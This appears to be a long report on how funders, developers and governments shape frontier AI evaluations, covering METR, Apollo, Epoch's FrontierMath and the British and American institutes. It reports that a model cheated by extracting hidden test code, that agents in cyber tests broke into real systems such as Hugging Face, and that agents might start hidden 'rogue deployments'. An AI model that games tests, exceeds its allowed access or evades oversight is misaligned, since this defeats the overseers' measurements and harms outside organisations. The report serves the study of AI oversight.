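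Apollo's record counts against the suspicion that paying clients get favourable results. Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It also found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any earlier model, and it declined to give Claude Opus 4.6 a formal assessment. But honest reporting doesn't show who chose what to test, and nearly all of Apollo's tests concern one kind of danger.

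METR is also one of twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that promotes independent evaluation. Another member, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, hosted the forum's public launch, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI. AVERI is a think tank that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded to promote outside audits. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that it does not intend to conduct audits itself. The members' interests extend beyond catastrophic risks. Transluce has announced a mental health evaluation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, is also a member.

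### The funders behind 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators work with several developers, and some developers fund the evaluators that help test their models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the outside tests, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

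Funding would look more concentrated than chance even if no funder had any influence on the tests, because foundations differ enormously in wealth and most have no interest in AI. The more important finding is that there are only a handful of outside evaluators, so their interests largely determine which risks anyone outside the company checks before release. The 68% may not match the share of effort, because a count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a months-long investigation.

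The study can include only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, and some will not be public. For example, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) outlines a policy under which information about funding and relationships with AI companies can fall into any of six confidentiality levels. Hidden links could raise or lower the estimate, since an evaluator may have one large unnamed donor or many small ones. Developers also decide which outside tests to cite, so any test a developer preferred not to mention would be missing from the 519.

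Company money can reach outside evaluators indirectly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023, partly to support independent evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million and reports more than 100 competitive proposals for one funding round.

Epoch AI itemises its income in unusual detail. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor account for about $47.8 million of the $50 million for which it gives amounts, or roughly 96%. Epoch has also done paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, built a software engineering benchmark for METR, and invested part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It insists on full editorial independence over what it publishes, and its disclosures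 at least let outsiders see the conflicts they need to judge.

### Why METR times software tasks

METR's best-known measure comes from its fear that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people, and that events could move too quickly for anyone to respond. AI that does AI research would make this more likely, because each generation could speed up work on the next. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore lists the acceleration of AI research among the things to analyse inside a company.

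Evaluators can't test a model by having it run a whole research laboratory. But much AI research consists of writing, running and fixing code, so METR gives agents software tasks and measures how long a task they can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it, which puts a five-minute fix and a week-long project on the same scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

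METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems. METR either times people on a task or estimates how long they would take. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt simply passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

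where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that the horizon had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results were generally within the earlier margins of error.

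The same author complained that readers overstate the measure's precision and misunderstand it. A ten-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of doing a job that would take a person ten hours, not that it can work alone for ten hours.

The 2025 paper found that horizons for 80% success were roughly five times shorter than those for 50%. That makes β about 0.86 in the formula, so an agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, that is about three minutes. The curve is least trustworthy at such extremes, so the figure is only a rough illustration, but it shows how an agent can have a long time horizon and still make frequent mistakes on short jobs.

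The measure also covers a narrow kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Agents also did much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure.

By June 2026 the measure was breaking down even on software. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with the cheating:

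| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. According to METR, their review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

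A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on a wider range of evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, while Apollo, which shares METR's worry, does much of its work in artificial test scenarios.

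The worry is a reason to choose software tasks, but software is also the easiest work for a machine to mark pass or fail, and METR's measure needs thousands of marked attempts. Convenience would have led to much the same tests. Apollo's work is better evidence that evaluators' concerns matter, because deception is hard to define and score, and an evaluator looking for convenient tests would have avoided it. Even so, METR and Apollo chose their missions before finding donors who shared them. Philanthropy may have done more to determine which missions could grow than to change any evaluator's mind.

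### Doubts about the evaluators' independence

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry to inspect it. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

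METR has other connections to funders. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls, now works there. METR also receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict among the staff on an assessment would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman uses this test to criticize METR, inviting readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" between them and the inspectors.

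The essay documents relationships but gives no case where one of them changed a finding. Bak-Coleman might fairly reply that the argument is about structure and public trust. Some overlap is also hard to avoid while few people know how to test these systems. But the overlap matters for the choice of what to test even if every published result is honest, because people with the same training and donors are likely to worry about the same things.

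In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was still a current model, Anton Leicht focuses more on which results get attention. Leicht thinks journalists and social media reward dramatic findings about capability, and that developers can benefit from them too, since evidence that a model is dangerously good at planning is also evidence that it is good at planning. Results about propensity, meaning how often a model would actually misbehave, bring less reward because misbehavior at a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as at 50%. Evaluators therefore have a reason to neglect propensity.

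Leicht's argument about incentives fits the fame of METR's time horizon, a capability measure, better than it fits Apollo. Apollo often tests propensity, and many of its summaries are undramatic. In July 2026, for example, it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. The incentives Leicht describes seem to affect what the public hears about more than what these two evaluators do.

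Leicht also objects that the same funders support both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary, less mission-driven commercial firms that governments or civil society can hire. Apollo only partly fits this model. It is now a for-profit company, but its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified before the US Senate in 2026 about the dangers of scheming and what should be done about them.

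Uma Kalkar and colleagues make the broadest criticism in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They warn of industry capture, because outside evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. They also warn of ideological capture, citing a finding that evaluators and company staff share social networks and similar schools of thought about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". They argue that a focus on catastrophe suits developers. A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of an event that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of the harm AI does is far smaller, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to look at reliability, accessibility and effects on work as well.

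Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American legislation only partly supports their argument. Of the eight enacted or proposed measures it lists, three focus on catastrophic risk (an Illinois law and two federal proposals). Connecticut's pilot programme uses harm standards set by the state, and Ohio's bill would let evaluators choose their risks. But the three catastrophic-risk measures are the ones aimed at frontier developers, and Illinois will require those developers to commission independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues also work for evaluation organisations, which might gain business if the law covered more kinds of harm.

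### How far the replies go

Defenders of the current arrangement can point out that nobody else would have paid. Leicht concedes this, crediting safety-focused money with letting evaluators study dangers that the commercial testing market does not cover. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) noted that most testing rested on voluntary commitments, which gave companies little incentive to pay. Running tests was often only about a tenth of the total cost, so a customer who paid only for a run would leave most of the bill to someone else. Philanthropists still fill such gaps. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant for Apart Research to test models for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office, before the Office's enforcement powers took effect.

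This argument justifies some philanthropic funding, but it doesn't explain why the money should come from so few sources or go mainly to catastrophic risks. Nobody sells tests of the mistakes that ordinary users run into, either, so the argument would equally support paying for those. It has also weakened since 2024. Apollo says customers are now arriving, and the Illinois audits will bring more, although for the same risks that philanthropists already favoured. Evaluators also need access as well as money, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that METR still relies on AI companies for it, despite having reduced its dependence on the field's main donors.

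The Forum has answered the charge of dependence more directly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, concerns evaluators who work inside a company with access like that of its privileged employees. Anthropic and OpenAI committed themselves to such arrangements that month. The letter asks companies to meet five conditions:

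- evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on their findings; companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them;
- companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and views, and let them disclose their disagreements;
- evaluators should be able to publish their findings, subject only to a time-limited process for removing sensitive information;
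- companies should not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should be secure even if their findings are unflattering;
- evaluators should get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

These conditions address most of the ways a company could pressure its evaluator. The publishing rule would have prevented the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. The ban on other significant business would cause a problem for Apollo if a frontier developer bought much of its monitoring software. The requirement for several evaluators with different views partly addresses the fear of a monoculture.

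The letter does little to address Bak-Coleman's main point, however. It bars companies from owning evaluators but does not bar evaluators from sharing donors or taking money from people who have invested in the companies. At most, the duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts might cover these cases. The letter also does not require anyone to test for everyday harm, since companies would choose evaluators across a range of "priority risk areas" that it does not define. Its conditions are voluntary, though the signatories want such rules to be enforced.

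In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cyber tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

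Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims". The break-ins show that agents can attack real organisations without anyone intending it, though they don't prove those predictions. They also suggest that the evaluators had been testing for a relevant risk. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. A few weeks earlier, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited test environments to uncover hidden tests, a milder form of the same behaviour.

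The break-ins are weaker as evidence about priorities. All of them happened during hacking tests, so they give little idea of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. They show that one neglected danger was real, but not whether others deserved some of the money. They also exposed a gap in the evaluators' methods. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Yet most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

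In November, Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators examine training, testing and internal deployment over four months. This access should let them see problems earlier, but it also gives OpenAI more access to withdraw if it dislikes what they publish.

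## Government institutes: how changes of mandate changed what was tested

METR and Apollo Research chose their missions before looking for money, whereas government institutes get both from political leaders, who can change the mission at any time. In 2025 the British and American governments each gave an existing AI testing body a new name and new instructions, less than four months apart. Both bodies kept publishing, so comparing their tests from before and after the change gives unusually good evidence of how a funder's instructions can affect what is tested.

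### Britain's original remit

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Ministers set out its mission, to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). They expected early evaluations to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as hacking, weapons work and large disinformation campaigns;
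- societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- loss of control, for example through an AI system that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The same policy paper contained two reasons the institute might still lean towards security. Only governments could run tests that needed very sensitive knowledge, and the institute was to focus on research that universities and companies could not or did not do.

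The AI Safety Institute tested for bias at first. In an experiment published in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024), staff invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. A language model, acting as the teenager's friend in an app, recommended a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The team chose career advice because a difference in later earnings is a concrete harm. It also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images with newer models, and found that the images were better but still biased.

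The institute was already moving away from bias, which had disappeared from its published priorities by October 2024, four months before any minister ruled it out. It had said its next studies of society would focus on psychological effects and on how AI affects people's beliefs. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave manipulation of people's beliefs and unsafe advice as examples of societal impact. By then the societal impacts team had also taken on criminal misuse and "social destabilisation".

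### What ministers said in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

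Half of the exclusion had no effect, because freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's four areas. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's account fits the tests better than it fits the 2023 remit, which covered both safety and security and gave societal impacts the same weight as weapons and hacking.

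Loss of control remained a concern after the change of mandate. Ten days later, the government warned in a written statement to Parliament that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

Critics saw a larger shift. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government seemed to be pivoting from safety to national security. The 2023 remit had named the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as a source of work on societal impacts. AI Now (2025), an American policy institute, objected to the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models are themselves a national security risk because of their cyber vulnerabilities.

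### British tests before and after

The AI Security Institute's blog lists about 25 posts from before the renaming and about 70 from the twenty months after it, which allows a comparison of titles from the two periods. Titles are a crude guide to what an institute tests, and the institute keeps some results private.

No title in either period mentions bias. The institute continued to study how AI affects people, and it files this work under "Human Influence", a label it gave to one post before the renaming and four after it. The later four cover whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The research on voters suggests that politically awkward subjects were not banned. The persuasion study appeared in *Science*. In February 2026 the institute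 also published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks, which is close to what Open Philanthropy's impacts call had asked for.

Crime became more prominent, with posts on future AI-enabled crimes, images of child sexual abuse, and a method for measuring how much AI helps fraudsters. The new team and the Home Office partnership are the obvious cause, although some of this work had begun under the old name.

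The biggest change came a year or more after the renaming. The institute published all ten of its titles containing the word "cyber" after 19 February 2026. It had tested hacking since at least May 2024, so the new remit did not introduce the subject. The remit had also made cyberattacks an official priority a year earlier without any such surge, so a better explanation is that the models improved. In 2026 the institute found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and it published separate cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

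The British renaming mostly confirmed a focus that already existed, but the minister's exclusion of bias may have kept the institute from returning to that subject. In 2023 the government had expected the institute's areas to expand as it grew. The institute grew from about two dozen researchers in early 2024 to more than thirty by that May, and it has since taken on many new subjects, but it has not returned to bias.

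The institute explained the gap by saying that it avoided duplicating other people's work, and universities had studied bias in AI for years. This division of work is reasonable as long as someone keeps funding the university research. Ease of scoring can't explain the gap, because a program could mark the career test by counting job titles, which is far simpler than setting up a simulated corporate network for an agent to attack.

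### The American institute gets a new job

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with Britain, drafted guidelines for developers, and studied attacks that hijack AI agents.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). None of the institute's earlier publications that NIST still lists is about speech.

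Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which were familiar subjects. He put new emphasis on comparing American AI with that of "adversaries", tracking the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. He also told the centre to represent American interests against "burdensome" regulation by other governments.

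Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* said that the institute's core mission continued under a new name, and took this as a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The centre's published evaluations support MacKenzie's view in the dangers they test for, and Carvao's in whose models they cover.

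| Model | Developer's country | Published | Subject of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US | November 2024 | Joint test with the UK before release |
| o1 | US | December 2024 | Joint test with the UK before release |
| *Lutnick's new instructions* | | *June 2025* | |
| Several DeepSeek models | China | Autumn 2025 | Performance, cost, security and adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Spring 2026 | Capabilities |
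| GLM-5.2 | China | July 2026 | General and hacking ability, safeguards, security |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | Hacking, jointly with the UK |
| GLM-5.3 | China | After 14 August 2026 | The new model from GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai |

The first DeepSeek report shows the effect of the new mandate most clearly. The centre found that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Cost and adoption are not safety risks, and a body asked only about weapons and hacking would have had little reason to measure them, but Lutnick had asked about competition.

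American models still appear in these reports, but as points of comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model's overall ability as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. It described the model's safeguards and security as mixed.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One part gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Another part simulated a 32-step attack on a company network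 that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could break into small, badly defended networks on its own if given initial access.

For this comparison, the testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, which members of the public can't do. The American government therefore has detailed results for American models. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the centre signed agreements in May 2026 that allow it to test those three companies' models before release, and it had already renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. The change may be mostly in what the centre publishes.

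The British institute went on publishing evaluations devoted to American models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the American one did not. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, because both institutes faced the same models and often used similar tests. Money might explain part of it, since the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has to be selective. But it could have devoted its few public reports to the models most Americans use, and its instructions directed it towards China instead.

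By March 2026 the centre's priorities were explicit. Its chief of staff presented five focus areas in a slide deck for NIST's advisory committee (NIST, 2026): wider adoption of AI in the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and protection of that AI from adversaries. The list does not include biased decisions or bad advice to users. The centre did publish some work with wider uses, such as a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment and a paper on the statistics of evaluation.

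### The American centre in late 2026

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims by people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later. Either the order spared Chinese models or officials did not apply it strictly.

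The centre has stopped publishing test results for named models, but it still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to "uplift" studies, which measure how much AI helps people do something they could otherwise do less well or not at all. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, therefore overstates the change when it says that by November the centre had "stopped publishing its research". Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

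In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

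In the autumn the centre also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The task list on its NIST web page is almost word for word Lutnick's from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In 2025 the centre's instructions had changed along with its name, but in 2026 the bigger changes were to who runs it and who sees its findings.

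### ARIA and the cancelled research grants

NIST also launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024 to study what happens when people use AI systems in realistic conditions. Testers would work at three levels, checking whether a system had its claimed abilities, trying to make it misbehave, and then watching people use it as they might in daily life. The pilot covered everyday tasks such as planning meals and finding travel directions. Field tests are a good way to find problems that laboratory tests can miss, such as a system misleading someone with a food allergy.

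NIST's recent AI announcements, which run from before April 2026 to December, do not mention ARIA. They cover the centre's security work, subsidies for computer chips, and a consortium on AI innovation and adoption. NIST may have ended ARIA, let it lapse after the pilot or continued it quietly, so the omission is weak evidence that Lutnick's order ended it. But the order had directed the centre's effort elsewhere. Field tests with human participants are also slow and expensive, so they would have been vulnerable under any government that wanted quick answers about hacking.

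The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university computing research, acted more directly. On 18 April 2025 it announced that it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including research on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation and disinformation. It said it would not support work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe protected speech. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring. In June a federal judge ordered the NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers.

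Most of the cancelled grants did not involve testing AI, so their total is not a measure of how many AI evaluations were lost. But a study of whether a chatbot treats women differently, or spreads false claims about vaccines, clearly risked falling into one of the named categories. The cancellations are also stronger evidence of a funder's influence than an exclusion in a call for proposals, because the NSF had already approved these projects and reviewers had judged them worth funding.

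These changes also weaken the case for leaving bias testing to universities, at least in the United States. Within four months, British ministers ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects for their institute, the NSF stopped funding research on diversity and misinformation, and Lutnick attacked censorship. The politics changed in that time, but the ease of scoring bias and the models' tendency to stereotype did not.

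### The international network

Officials launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The page for NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the network, although the American centre only took that name seven months after the launch.

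The members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as London and Washington had from their institutes' names, but did not replace it with "security" or "innovation". By choosing "measurement", they avoided committing to a view of which risks matter, which is probably convenient for governments that disagree about them. The network already emphasized security before the name change. Its joint exercise on AI agents, whose results came out in July 2025, concentrated on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

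Since the renaming, members have mainly published advice on method, first on automated tests and then, after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, on evaluation practice more generally. They had discussed method before the renaming too, and there are too few publications to tell whether they have given up joint testing or are agreeing on rules before doing more of it.

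## AI developers as funders: FrontierMath, GDPval and the results companies publish

Government institutes see a new model late in its development, while its developer tests it throughout, decides which results to announce, and sometimes pays outsiders to write the tests. The best-documented case of a developer paying for a test is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built with money from OpenAI.

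### What OpenAI bought

By late 2024 the leading models were scoring above 90% on MATH and on GSM-8K, a set of simpler problems, so neither benchmark was useful for comparing them. That November, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a much harder test. More than 60 mathematicians helped produce its hundreds of unpublished problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

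Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that a program can check, such as an exact whole number or a matrix. The writers chose large numbers and complicated objects as answers so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. The model can run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer.

Work on the benchmark began before OpenAI paid for it. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms:

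- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can read the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch holds back.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly name OpenAI as the sponsor.

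OpenAI did not choose the subject of FrontierMath, but it paid for the benchmark at full scale and got access that no competitor had. Epoch AI's list of funders does not give the value of the contract.

### What the mathematicians didn't know

Epoch asked for permission to disclose the deal before the November launch. It received permission only shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

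In January 2025 a contractor on the FrontierMath project complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email problems or write them up in online editors. The contractor believed most contributors had concluded that only Epoch would run the benchmark. Some of the paper's named authors may not have known who was funding the project.

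Other people on the forum explained that access mattered because a company that holds the problems can run them on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, while one that has to ask Epoch for a result learns only how good its finished model is. Some contributors had probably hoped to help build a warning sign for dangerous AI, and feared they had helped OpenAI build such AI sooner. Ajeya Cotra had polled colleagues about a similar worry before Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls, but those calls did not give one developer privileged access to a test.

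Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised on the forum and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One reader urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, but a contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check it. Another participant agreed that Epoch had made a mistake but still expected the public benefit of a good measurement to outweigh any acceleration of AI development.

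Besiroglu also said that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing who funded the work. Epoch later said that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a company without naming it. Epoch told some mathematicians about the company's sponsorship, but not systematically, so the contract explains only part of the secrecy.

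Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce sponsors publicly. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, went further and committed Epoch to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. The new policy did not change the existing deal or OpenAI's access to part of Tier 4, a further set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch released in July 2025.

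### Whether access helped OpenAI

Epoch could not check o3's score when OpenAI announced it because the held-back set was not ready. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the result but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet, according to The Decoder. Epoch's own tests later gave different results from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Any of these would be legitimate, but outsiders could not tell which applied.

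Tier 4 allowed a better check for memorisation, because OpenAI had 28 of its 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. In early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI held and 10 of the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar pattern for the next model, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI held and 55% of the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. A model that had memorised solutions would have done better on the problems OpenAI held.

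This is good evidence against memorisation. It does not rule out the use of the test in experiments, because a company that used a maths test to choose between training methods would improve on the held-back problems too. OpenAI's access did not guarantee it first place. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of Tier 4, 13 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*).

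### Errors, saturation and successors

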